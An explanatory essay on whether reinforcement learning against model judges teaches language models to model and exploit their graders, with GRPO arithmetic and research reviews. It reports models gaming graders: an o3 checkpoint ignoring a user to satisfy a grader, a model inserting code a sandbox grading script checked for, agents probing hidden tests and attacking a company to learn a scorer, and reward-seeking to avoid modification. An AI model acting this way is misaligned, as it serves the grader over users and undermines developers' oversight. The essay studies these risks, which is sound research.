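# Does training against model judges reward modeling the grader?

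## How a model judge becomes a reward, and what modeling the grader means

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models apply it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The model being trained (the policy) writes answers to prompts, and a grader scores each answer. The grader can be a program, a person or another model.

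Programs can grade some work well, such as arithmetic answers and code that has tests. A score from a program is called a verifiable reward. No program can check whether a summary of a research paper is clear and fair, and paying people to read every summary in a long training run is expensive. Developers therefore use a model judge, which is either a general language model with grading instructions or a network they have trained to output scores (a reward model). A score from a model judge is called a judged reward.

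A policy can raise its scores by getting better at the task. It can also raise them, even without cheating, by learning what its particular grader scores highly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue that a model guided by its grader's preferences is least reliable where oversight is missing or flawed. It is unsettled whether training against model judges teaches policies to follow the grader's preferences, and whether it does so more than training against grading programs.

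### From scores to a changed policy

When a policy is trained to summarize research papers, a training step starts with a paper as the prompt. The policy writes several summaries, which differ because it picks each word partly at random, and the judge scores them all. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights slightly, so that summaries that scored above the group's average become more probable and those that scored below it become less probable. In practice, one step covers many papers, and training runs for hundreds or thousands of steps.

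A common algorithm of this type is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *OR Else* (2026) traces to DeepSeekMath, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. For each answer it computes a number called the advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's score, m is the group's mean score, and s is the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread. A positive A means that the answer scored above the group's mean. If every answer gets the same score, r − m and s are both zero. *OR Else* adds a small constant to s to avoid dividing by zero, so A is zero for every answer in that case.

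Dividing by s can make small differences in score count as much as large ones. Suppose the judge gives four summaries the scores 9, 7, 7 and 5. The mean is 7, s is about 1.41, and the advantages are roughly 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four summaries are good and the judge instead gives them 7.2, 7.1, 7.1 and 7.0, the advantages are the same, so a gap of a tenth of a point pushes the policy as hard as a gap of two points did. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same effect for right-or-wrong scores, where s shrinks and the advantages grow when nearly all the answers in a group are correct or nearly all are wrong.

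The version of GRPO in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) limits how far the policy moves in two ways. It stops pushing an answer's probability once that probability has moved a set distance from where it was when the policy wrote the answer, and it applies a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a fixed reference copy of itself. DeepSeek still uses GRPO in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), with reward models fitted to each domain's criteria for success. Other developers keep the older method, in which a second network (a critic) estimates the expected score, replacing the group average.

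In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against a model judge. The policies wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the judge rated each answer's quality from 0 to 9. The reward was the judge's expected score, so an answer received a reward of 7.6 if the judge put 60 percent probability on an 8 and 40 percent on a 7. The researchers chose this to distinguish more finely between answers. As a side effect, eight good answers that would all have received an 8 now get slightly different rewards, and the formula turns those differences into full-sized advantages. The researchers also dropped the drift penalty by default because they saw no gain from it.

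Standard GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage, so a single step carries no information about which sentence raised the score. That information emerges only over many steps, as the same judge scores the policy's varied answers. To speed up learning on open-ended tasks, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, used the gradients inside the judge to measure how strongly each word contributed to its verdict, then divided the reward among the words accordingly. This also gives the policy much more detailed information about what affects the judge's verdict, though they did not test what the policy came to represent about the judge.

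A trained policy's quirks can also come from the training objective rather than the grader. *OR Else* cites work on a bias in GRPO's objective that can favor longer answers. A policy that grows wordy under a model judge may therefore have learned nothing about the judge's preferences.

### Graders, from answer keys to overall quality

Graders differ in how much judgment they require, and an exact-match grader requires almost none. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training in which an answer earns 1 if it is equivalent to the known solution and 0 otherwise, and these scores go into the advantage formula above. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using similar rules to grade instruction following and output format as well when training Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

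Developers grade code with unit tests, short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the results. They can hide the tests so that the policy has to solve the general problem. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the developer StepFun, describes 50,000 verified coding environments drawn from more than 15,000 software repositories, where the reward comes from unit tests and the results of running the code.

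A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether the policy's answer means the same as a known correct one. Qwen3's developers used an earlier model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as this kind of judge because rule-based checkers reject some correct answers written in an unexpected form. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) used the same judge and also trained a much smaller one on 160,000 examples. In StepFun's tests, model-based checking of science and mathematics answers beat a standard rule-based checker by 2 percent on average over 450 training steps. *Step 3.5 Flash* classes these rewards as "verifiable", a common usage that obscures the difference between verifiable and judged rewards. They are judged rewards because a model decides whether the answers match, even if the reference answer leaves it little discretion.

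A rubric, a written list of criteria, gives the judge more to decide. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes how to combine the judge's verdicts into one number. Each criterion has a weight, positive for a desirable property and negative for an undesirable one, and the judge answers yes or no to each. Ignoring the signs of the weights, the reward is the total weight of the desirable properties present and the undesirable ones absent, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. For a paper summary, the rubric might give 5 for stating the main result, 3 for stating the sample size and −2 for overstating the findings. A summary with the result, no sample size and no overstatement earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

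Developers vary the scheme. *DR Tulu* (2025), a system that writes long research reports, lets the judge give half credit. StepFun's judge for research reports also has a middle grade, but the developers convert it to a yes-or-no reward because the middle grade often didn't match experts' grades. In an unusual setup, Zhang and colleagues use a frozen copy of the initial policy as the judge, so the policy and its grader start with the same weights. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), on models that predict how a computer environment will respond to an action, mixes a rubric judge with program checks in a ratio of nine to one and uses the checks to guard against inflated scores.

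Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways that grading with a rubric can fail. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, for example by accepting "a large trial" as a statement of the sample size. Or the rubric may omit something that matters, such as accuracy, in which case even a faultless judge will reward the wrong summary.

The least constrained judges score overall quality without an answer key or checklist. Examples include the judge Liu and colleagues used to rate answers from 0 to 9 and the reward model that Qwen3's developers trained on human preferences. StepFun's judge for open-ended tasks compares the policy's answer with a fixed alternative, and the reward is based on the judge's confidence that the policy's answer is better. StepFun's developers also added a length penalty and gave zero reward to answers with fabricated citations or overconfident claims,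 presumably because they did not trust the judge alone to mark such answers down.

### A summarizer and its confident prose

Suppose the judge of paper summaries scores confident prose above equally accurate hedged prose. Its designers wanted accuracy and clarity, so the extra points for confidence are judge-specific taste, a systematic part of the score that does not track the quality they wanted. After enough training, the policy writes confident summaries. Several different mechanisms could explain this, and they predict different behavior when conditions change.

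The simplest thing the policy can learn is a habit, which requires no concept of a judge. Confident phrasing earned reward, so training made it more likely, and the policy now produces it routinely. Telling this policy that a new judge prefers caution would not change its summaries. Højmark and colleagues, citing an argument by Alex Turner, stress that a model can reliably collect high reward without representing reward.

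Modeling the grader requires more than a habit, because the policy must represent what the grader rewards and use that representation to choose its output. For example, it might internally estimate how the judge would score a sentence and choose its wording accordingly. On an unfamiliar task, such as writing a grant application, a policy with only the habit would fall back on its stock phrases, while one that estimates scores would find whatever wording the judge would have scored highest, including wording that training never rewarded.

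Such an estimate can still be rigid. If it does not update on news of a cautious new judge, the policy keeps writing for the old one. That policy models its grader but shows little or no reward-seeking, which is the degree to which behavior depends causally on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A strongly reward-seeking summarizer hedges when it believes the judge rewards hedging and asserts when it believes the opposite. Højmark and colleagues combine representation and dependence in a single definition, although a model can represent the grader's preferences without its behavior depending on them. Their contrastive belief test measures the dependence by training two copies of a model on documents that imply opposite grader preferences and comparing what the copies do. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs. The same model may follow rules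 of thumb about user satisfaction in conversation and reason about graders when it writes code.

A policy with reward-channel focus goes further still and aims at the reward, or at the process that produces it, rather than at the task. A reward-seeking summarizer need not do this. It may take the judge's preference for hedging as evidence of what readers want, and hedge for the readers' sake. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments, where models inferred one party's wishes from documents about another's, so they redesigned their test to make the grader's wishes conflict with the user's or the developer's. A summarizer with reward-channel focus would follow the judge over the readers when the two conflict. It might address a line of its summary to the judge, or look for the scoring script. One of their transcripts, which they describe as cherry-picked, fits this pattern.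 A user asked a training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, a block of metadata showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the request in order to satisfy the grader.

A policy is a terminal reward-seeker if it seeks the grader's approval for its own sake, and an instrumental one if it seeks approval for some further end, such as avoiding modification so that it keeps its aims. The definition of reward-seeking covers both. Both write the summary the judge prefers as long as the judge's verdict has consequences. Their behavior diverges when oversight no longer has consequences for the policy, because the instrumental reward-seeker then has no reason to please the judge.

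Metagaming and exploits are related but distinct. Metagaming is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story the task presents. For example, a model summarizing a paper might remark in its reasoning that the paper looks like a planted test. A model can reason this way and still ignore the grader's preferences. An exploit is an output that scores high while plainly failing the task, such as a "summary" consisting only of a claim that it is complete and accurate. A model can produce an exploit without modeling the grader. An agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for instance, learned to circle endlessly and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. Højmark and colleagues do not count this as reward-seeking because the agent had no awareness of its situation.

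### The exact question

Exploits are therefore poor evidence of whether a policy models its grader. The question is clearer if we leave exploits out and compare only acceptable answers. Does the reward still favor a policy that represents its grader, and does it do so more when the grader is a model?

The advantage formula gives a reason to suspect that training against model judges rewards modeling the grader. When eight answers to a math problem all match the answer key, every advantage is zero, so the training step favors none of them. But a model judge will rarely give eight accurate summaries identical scores, and the formula enlarges any differences. Training against the judge therefore continues to favor some acceptable answers over others.

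Training against a model judge selects for whatever the judge favors. If it favors confident prose, a policy that always writes confidently gets as much reward as one that predicts the judge's scores. Modeling the judge adds reward only where a fixed habit would fail, for example if the judge favors confidence in summaries of clinical trials and caution in summaries of theoretical work. Programs used as graders also score some acceptable answers differently. A correct function can fail a hidden test because it returns its results in a different format from the one the test expects, so a policy can gain reward by guessing the expected format.

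Released models are hard to use as evidence for this comparison because their training mixes graders. *DeepSeek-V4* and *Step 3.5 Flash* both describe training separate expert models for domains such as mathematics and coding, with rewards suited to each domain, and then distilling the experts into one model. Anything the final model represents about graders could have come from any of the experts. A cleaner comparison changes the grader and keeps the task fixed. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* did this with rule-based and model-based rewards, but its judges worked from reference answers, which left little room for the judges' own preferences. It also evaluated the trained models on whether they answered correctly, which cannot distinguish a policy that represents its grader from one that has just learned the subject.

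## The view that judged rewards pay for predicting the judge

One view holds that judged rewards encourage modeling the grader more than verifiable rewards do. On this view, a model judge consistently scores some acceptable answers above others. Which answers it favors depends on the prompt and the rubric, so no fixed habit earns all the available reward. A policy that predicts what the judge will favor on each prompt therefore outscores one that relies on habits, and training reinforces whatever scores higher. With a verifiable reward, where a program passes every correct answer, a policy that already answers correctly gains no further reward by predicting the grader.

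Højmark and colleagues make the last part of this argument about graders in general. Because tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many training environments, they expect further reinforcement learning to make models more likely to discover and rely on this strategy. Citing Kirchner and colleagues (2024) and Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), they add that when the grader is flawed, such a model pursues what looks correct over what is correct. Ajeya Cotra made a related argument in 2022 that a model that learns human raters' blind spots can outscore an honest one, and she called this "playing the training game".

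*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors and compares rules with model judges. Rules that match answers against a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while judges that write out a verdict mostly err by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that switching from rules to judges is dangerous only if the policy can trigger the judge's wrong acceptances. Their comparison is about wrong answers, but the view discussed in this section also covers judges that never accept one.

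### Random and systematic error

A judge's score can be wrong in two ways. The judge may give the same summary a 7 on one reading and an 8 on the next, or it may add half a point to every confident summary. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if, among cases with the same correct verdict, it does not depend on the prompt or the answer, and systematic if it does. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, as Gupta and Joshi point out, but not random ones.

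Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, worked out a simple case of random error. They trained policies to write short Python programs and scored the programs with unit tests. With probability p, they inverted every test result for a whole group of answers. Leaving aside a small penalty for bad formatting, inversion turns each reward r into 1 − r and so reverses the sign of every advantage. The average advantage is then

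(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At p = 0.2, the average training signal is 60 percent of its normal size and still points in the right direction. For one of the models tested, scores on held-out problems stayed within about one percentage point of the clean runs at noise rates up to 20 percent, although the confidence intervals allow larger losses. Flipping results for individual answers or tests at a rate of 10 percent lowered scores by three to five points, because it scrambled the ranking within each group. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs. The researchers drew both kinds of noise afresh each time a prompt came up, so the policy had no consistent error to exploit. They note that this does not model a grader's persistent blind spots.

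Egashira and colleagues planted persistent errors in an exact grader for arithmetic problems by making it accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with it and still reasoned mostly correctly, but its accuracy stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the policy wrote Python-like code and gave an arbitrary number as the output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python", compared with 85.6 percent with a correct grader. In another run, the grader rejected every answer in English, and a Qwen model switched to Chinese. Moderate random error slowed training but barely changed the final result.

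These experiments show that policies learn to exploit a grader's systematic errors, at least when the errors are large and simple. But a policy can get the extra reward through a habit such as opening with "Certainly", so the experiments do not show that policies learn to predict the grader.

### The tastes of real judges

Real judges make both random and consistent errors. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that model judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts 86 percent of the time and with one another 76 percent of the time. If judges differed only by chance, the two rates would be about equal, so the ten-point gap is a rough sign of stable differences between them. It doesn't measure preferences that the judges share.

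Studies have identified some of these preferences. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found that judges of summaries prefer text with low perplexity, which is text that a language model can easily predict. They also found low agreement between a judge's repeated ratings, so part of each score was noise. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found a bias related to answer length in all but Skywork. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same medical rubrics under different judges. The share of its answers that reached a 4,000-character limit ranged from 16 to 97 percent, depending on the judge.

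A stable difference between judges may have no effect on training. *FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark for financial research reports, had two judges score 19 models. The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.94, and the main difference was that one judge was consistently stricter. Taking half a point off every answer doesn't change the advantages, because the formula subtracts the group's mean. A judge's preference can affect the policy only if it changes how answers to the same prompt score relative to each other.

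The high correlation doesn't rule out such tastes, because it compares scores for whole models, which can differ widely in quality, while training compares several answers from one policy. Two judges can agree on which of 19 models writes the best reports and still disagree about which of eight similar reports is best.

### How much of a gain is taste

Taste can account for part of a policy's gains. As an invented example, suppose a judge's score is the sum of quality and taste, which are independent and normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring answer beats the average by about 1.59 points. Quality and taste contribute in proportion to their variances, 1 and 0.25, so about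 1.27 points of the gain come from quality and 0.32, or a fifth, from taste. GRPO weights all eight answers by their advantages instead of picking a winner, but the gain splits in the same ratio.

Taste's share of the gain grows if the answers become more alike in quality, which may happen as a policy gets very good at a task. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.5 and that of taste stays at 0.5, the highest-scored of eight answers beats the average by about 0.5 points on each, so half of the gain comes from taste.

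The same numbers show how much a policy gains from knowing the judge's taste. If a policy drafts eight answers internally and submits the one with the highest quality, it scores 1.42 points above average in the first case. Choosing by quality plus taste raises that margin to 1.59, or 12 percent more. In the second case, the same change raises the margin from 0.71 to 1.01, or 41 percent more. A policy thus benefits more from learning the judge's taste when it has less left to gain from quality.

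Random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 would look the same in a single round of selection, because luck would account for 0.32 points of the winner's score. But that luck doesn't come from any feature of the answer, so reinforcing the answer doesn't reproduce it in the next round.

Measurements of the actual split are scarcer. Gupta and Joshi cite one case, in which a policy trained against a model that scored individual reasoning steps lost 43 percent of its reward gain when its responses were rephrased. Rephrasing should leave the reasoning intact, so much of the gain apparently came from wording. The assumption that taste and quality are independent is also doubtful. Confident prose is sometimes clearer, and a policy that learns either trait will then learn some of the other.

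### Near-ties between good answers

Standard GRPO magnifies small gaps between scores. For example, if a judge scores four acceptable summaries 8.0, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.1, GRPO gives the first two an advantage of −1 and the other two an advantage of +1. If a program graded the same summaries and passed all four, each would get an advantage of zero.

The effect of that step depends on what caused the tenth-of-a-point difference. If the higher-scoring summaries are slightly clearer, the step improves the policy. If the difference is random, the updates from many such groups tend to cancel out. If it reflects the judge's preference for confident prose, the step only trains the policy to match that preference.

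The size of the push also depends on the algorithm. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it treats the four summaries the same as a group with two answers at 5 and two at 9. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips that division, so the summaries get advantages of −0.05 and +0.05, while the other group gets −2 and +2, which is forty times as much. Near-ties therefore count for far less under Dr. GRPO. The judge's taste still affects the groups that count, because dropping the division scales the contributions of quality and taste by the same factor. Many small pushes toward the same taste can also add up if most groups late in training are near-ties.

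Egashira and colleagues got similar results with Dr. GRPO, so policies can learn a systematic error without the rescaling. But their planted errors changed the reward by its full amount, so the results provide little evidence about a judge's preference that changes the score by a tenth of a point.

Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which every answer has the same reward. With a pass-or-fail program, those are the groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails. DAPO discards few groups when a judge gives finely graded scores, such as the expected scores Liu and colleagues used, because exact ties are then rare. A judge restricted to whole numbers would probably give all four summaries an 8, and DAPO would discard the group. But the policy would then also stop learning from small differences that are real.

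Liu, Harrington and colleagues tried a filter based on disagreement between two judges. If the judges' ratings of an answer differed by more than a set fraction of the scale, they replaced the answer's reward with the group's mean, so that its advantage was zero. In one configuration, the filter excluded about 5 percent of answers, and the trained policy scored slightly higher than policies trained with either judge alone. With the threshold at 30 percent, however, the filter ignores disagreements of a tenth of a point, and no filter of this kind can detect a preference that both judges share.

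### Where fixed habits fall short

A policy can earn much of the reward for matching a judge's taste by always using the tone the judge usually prefers, without predicting its preference on each prompt. Suppose that matching the judge's preferred tone is worth half a point, and that the judge prefers confidence on 95 percent of prompts and caution on the rest. A policy that is always confident earns 0.475 points on average, and perfect prediction would add only 0.025. If the judge prefers confidence on 60 percent of prompts, the same policy earns 0.3 points and perfect prediction would add 0.2.

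The strength of judges' tastes appears to vary by task. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added superficial cues to pairs of answers, such as where or when an answer originated. The cues moved verdicts moderately on factual questions and much more on creative writing. Since the cues had no bearing on quality, these shifts are a fairly pure measure of taste. But the cues were in the judge's prompt, which a policy may be unable to influence. Tastes can also vary in strength without changing direction. If a judge likes confidence a little in science summaries and a lot in stories, a policy still does best by always sounding confident.

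Judges are also sensitive to the wording of their instructions. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reviews research in which judges' verdicts changed after small rewordings that preserved the meaning, and their scores shifted when a rubric or the order of its attributes changed. Stureborg and colleagues found that when a judge rates several attributes in turn, earlier ratings influence later ones. This sensitivity supports the argument less than it might appear to, because developers can keep a judge's instructions fixed throughout a training run. The quirks caused by the wording then stay fixed too, and a model can learn a habit that fits them without having to predict the judge.

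When rubrics are written for individual prompts, the criteria change from prompt to prompt within a run. In the training setup of Liu, Harrington and colleagues, each question had its own weighted criteria, which were given to the judge but not to the policy. Predicting those criteria would raise the policy's reward, but most of that prediction requires only knowledge of the subject. If a rubric requires a warning about drug interactions, a policy with medical knowledge will include one without modeling the judge. Modeling the judge helps only where a criterion differs from what a well-informed reader would want, or where the judge applies a criterion in an unusual way.

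Even when the judge's preferences reverse between kinds of prompts, a policy might manage with a habit for each kind, such as sounding confident about clinical trials and cautious about theory papers. On familiar kinds of prompts, these habits can score as well as a model of the judge. How much predicting the judge helps then depends on how many habits the policy would need and how often training presents new kinds of prompts.

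### Predicting one model with another

Predicting the judge helps a policy only if the policy can do it. Supporters can argue that one language model should be able to predict another easily, because both learned from similar text. The extreme case is Zhang and colleagues' setup, in which the judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training.

Shared errors among model judges are indirect evidence for this view. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine model judges were all wrong on the same 51 items, about 5 percent of the total. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. On the items that every judge got wrong, "contradiction" made up 51 percent of the wrong labels, though it was the correct label for 16.5 percent of items overall.

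A standard formula converts such overlap into an effective number of independent judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Here k is the number of judges, c is the average correlation between their errors, and n is the number of independent judges they are worth. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is about 2.2. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the high-accuracy frontier judges they tested, including judges from different providers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If judges from different companies make the same mistakes, a policy from a third company may have learned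 enough from the same sources to predict them.

Models that write similarly can still judge differently. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), a study of models that assess the risk posed by merchants, contrasts its results with earlier work that found the text of more than seventy models strikingly similar. The evaluators' measured biases ranged from −0.33 to +0.77. A policy's own preferences could therefore be a very poor guide to its judge's.

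In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) tested prediction more directly by asking eleven models to predict, before answering a question, whether a judge would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, which used a rubric and, where the datasets supplied them, reference answers. Large models, especially those trained to reason, often predicted well without help, while smaller ones typically did no better than random guessing. The smaller models' predictions improved a good deal with fine-tuning, and also with a "report card" listing the grade each model had received most often on each dataset.

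The report card's success suggests that the models were mainly predicting their own competence. A model's usual grade on medical questions shows how well it answers them but almost nothing about what the judge prefers. The models also made their predictions before writing anything, whereas a policy that models its grader has to work out which of several possible answers would score best. A closer test would show a model two equally accurate summaries and ask which one a particular judge would prefer.

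A policy can also earn reward without predicting the judge if the two are similar. If a judge favors text that language models can easily predict, a similar policy will score well by writing as it normally does. Goel and colleagues found a related effect when they had nine judges decide, without an answer key, whether other models' answers were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models whose responses on a multiple-choice version resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Some of that favoritism may come from mistaken beliefs that the judge and the model share. A policy with those beliefs can earn reward by sincerely giving the same wrong answers its judge would give.

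### How large the incentive is

The edge of a policy that models its grader over one that models the user's wishes is roughly

d × p × m

where d is the share of prompts on which the grader and the user want different things, p is the share of those disagreements that the policy can predict, and m is the average reward at stake in each. The estimate assumes that the two policies behave alike on all other prompts.

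Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the judge and the reader disagree on 20 percent of summaries, the policy can predict half of those disagreements, and each one it predicts adds half a point on a ten-point scale. Predicting the judge then adds an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05 points per summary. If scores vary by about a point from one summary to the next, a gap of that size would reach two standard errors after roughly 3,200 summaries from each policy. The longest runs of Liu and colleagues lasted 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, or more than a million graded answers. An incentive too small to notice in any one group could therefore matter over a whole run.

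The edge vanishes if any of the three factors is zero. Højmark and colleagues describe the case where d is zero. When the grader rewards only what the developer intended, a reward-seeking policy and an aligned one can behave identically, so training can't penalize or favor the reward-seeking one. They argue that once the grader's judgment departs from the developer's intent, training pushes directly against the intended action.

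A positive edge does not guarantee that training will find the better strategy, because training can reinforce only what the policy already does at least occasionally. Egashira and colleagues studied this by making their grader accept answers that contained various three-word or three-token phrases. They recorded how often each phrase appeared before training and computed its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a correct grader would have given answers containing the phrase. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage ruined the policy's accuracy. Rare phrases with a positive one could still spread, because they grew along with correct answers, while rare phrases with a negative one faded. Likewise, a policy may not learn a judge's bias toward something the policy seldom writes and good answers seldom contain. Gupta and Joshi mention a study in which policies never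 exploited two of the eight biases researchers planted in a judge.

Training can reinforce grader-modeling only after a policy sometimes represents its judge and acts on that representation. Højmark and colleagues expect more capable models to meet this condition more easily, because models that better understand their situation can discover reward-seeking without additional training.

The same estimate applies when the grader is a program. Suppose hidden tests reject correct code on 2 percent of prompts because they expect an unusual output format, and the policy can predict half of these cases. Each case affects the whole reward, so the edge is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1, or 1 percent of the reward range. The judge in the earlier example offered 0.05 points out of ten, or half a percent. On these numbers, the tests reward grader-modeling more than the judge does, although they disagree with the user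 a tenth as often. Standard GRPO can reverse this result, because under it a half-point difference for tone among equally good summaries can move the policy as much as a failed test does among programs.

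## The view that verifiable rewards do this as much or more

In the numbers just given, modeling the grader raised reward more under a test suite than under a judge, even though the test suite's verdicts differed from the user's far less often. Some alignment researchers expect this to hold for verifiable rewards in general. A grading program checks only what its author wrote into it, so an answer can pass without doing what the user asked. A model judge reads the user's instructions along with the answer and can roughly follow their common-sense meaning. On this view, programs leave a wider gap between high reward and good work, which a policy can exploit by modeling its grader.

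### Which gaps pay

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested early-2025 coding agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it stood, because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. The sample is small, but it illustrates how much a test suite can leave out.

A gap of this kind rewards grader-modeling only where a choice that does nothing for the user raises the chance of passing. Tests that ignore formatting, for example, give tidy and untidy code the same score, so a policy gains nothing by predicting this. In the estimate d × p × m from the previous section, the reward at stake, m, is zero here.

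Ambiguous instructions can have that effect. Suppose a user asks for a function that lists the dates in a document in any order, but the hidden tests accept only a list that starts with the oldest date. If the policy writes eight functions that would all satisfy the user, and five happen to sort the dates that way, the group's mean score is 0.625 and its standard deviation is about 0.48. Those five get an advantage of about 0.77, and the other three get −1.29. A judge might have deducted a few hundredths of a point for the order, but the tests give those three no reward at all.

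Hidden tests therefore create an incentive to predict what they contain, though ordinary knowledge is often enough to do so. For example, sorting dates from oldest to newest is a common convention, and a policy that follows it will pass tests that use it without predicting the tests. Modeling the grader helps when the tests depart from convention and the prompt contains a clue, such as an example with the newest date first. If the policy can find the grading code, it doesn't need to guess. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues picked as an illustration, a model added an irrelevant string-parsing pattern to its program because a grading script in its sandbox checked for one.

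Very hard tasks create a different incentive. A problem that the policy always solves gives every answer an advantage of zero, so developers have reason to train on problems near the limit of its ability. Some of these will be too hard for it, and a few will be faulty and have no valid solution. Every honest answer to such a task scores zero. If one answer in eight passes illegitimately, its advantage is about 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, while each honest answer gets −0.38. An honest report that the task is impossible scores no higher than a wrong answer, whereas a judge could give it some credit.

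METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, including by trying to learn about hidden tests. METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect that rate, and the result doesn't link the behavior to one kind of training reward. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), AI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal its answers. But the agents wrongly believed that a model would also read their transcripts, so some of their interest in the scorer was in how a model would judge them.

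Neither case shows how much of the behavior comes from training on programs. Both also involve exploits, which a policy can find without modeling its grader. The dates example is closer to the question because every answer in it is acceptable.

### A judge that reads the instructions

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a judge grades software changes without running any code. An agent first explores the code base and writes a rubric for the task, and the judge then scores each proposed change against it. The researchers wanted an alternative to running tests because setting up an environment for each code base is hard at scale. In its description of the method, Scale Labs lists questions a good human reviewer would ask, such as whether a change fixes the root cause of a bug or just suppresses the symptom.

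A test suite may not check whether a change fixes the root cause of a bug. If a program crashes whenever it opens an empty file, a change that catches the error and silently continues could pass a test for the crash. A judge with a criterion about root causes would give that change a lower score, so the policy would gain nothing from learning how narrow the test was. For shortcuts like this one, the judge's scores match the user's preferences more closely than the test results do, which lowers d.

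However, the judge in this method never runs the code, so it may accept a change that looks like a proper fix but doesn't work, which a test would catch. Gupta and Joshi found this kind of error to be typical of judges that write out their verdicts. Reading the instructions therefore removes only some of the differences between what the grader rewards and what the user wants. Training against this judge shifts the reward away from predicting what tests omit and toward predicting what a reader will find convincing.

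### Graders that are hard to guess

A separate argument concerns p, the share of disagreements that a policy can predict. Developers can grade everyday coding help with elaborate rubrics and several judges, on prompts that resemble real use, such as ones that start partway through a long working session. A policy may then be unable to predict what a particular grader rewards. Some people who make this argument describe a spectrum. At one end, the policy can guess the reward and pursues it as hard as it can. At the other, it can only assume that the grader rewards some mixture of the user's wishes and long-term helpfulness, and the easiest way to score well is to do what the user wants.

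Proponents of the opposite view also cited variation in judges' preferences, as a reason why predicting the judge increases reward. Both arguments can be right, because they describe different kinds of variation. If the prompt reveals which preference applies, a policy can learn the pattern and get more reward than it would from a fixed habit. If the developer picks a judge at random for each prompt and the policy can't tell which one, its best strategy is to aim for the judges' average preference.

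Averaging judges' scores can remove much of the taste. In the earlier example, quality had a standard deviation of 1 and taste one of 0.5, so taste made up a fifth of the gain. With nine randomly chosen judges whose tastes are unrelated, the variance of their average taste is 0.25 / 9, or about 0.03, and taste's share of the gain a policy can learn drops below 3 percent. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. If their tastes overlap as much as the errors in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* did, nine judges are equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. The variance is then about 0.11, which raises taste's share to about 10 percent.

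It is still uncertain how hard real judges are to predict, because the models that Ashley and colleagues tested may mostly have been predicting their own competence. Like judges, test suites written by thousands of programmers have thousands of different quirks, and a policy that can't predict them has to fall back on writing good code.

Even if the argument is right, doing what the user wants doesn't show that the policy cares about the user. The policy may do ordinary good work because that is its best guess at what an unknown grader rewards, in which case it would change its behavior if it learned more about the grader. For a similar reason, Højmark and colleagues warn that training on a wider range of tasks may not remove reward-seeking. When a grader is hard to guess, a policy gains less extra reward by modeling it, but training doesn't penalize the policy for trying.

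### Literal genies and tricksters

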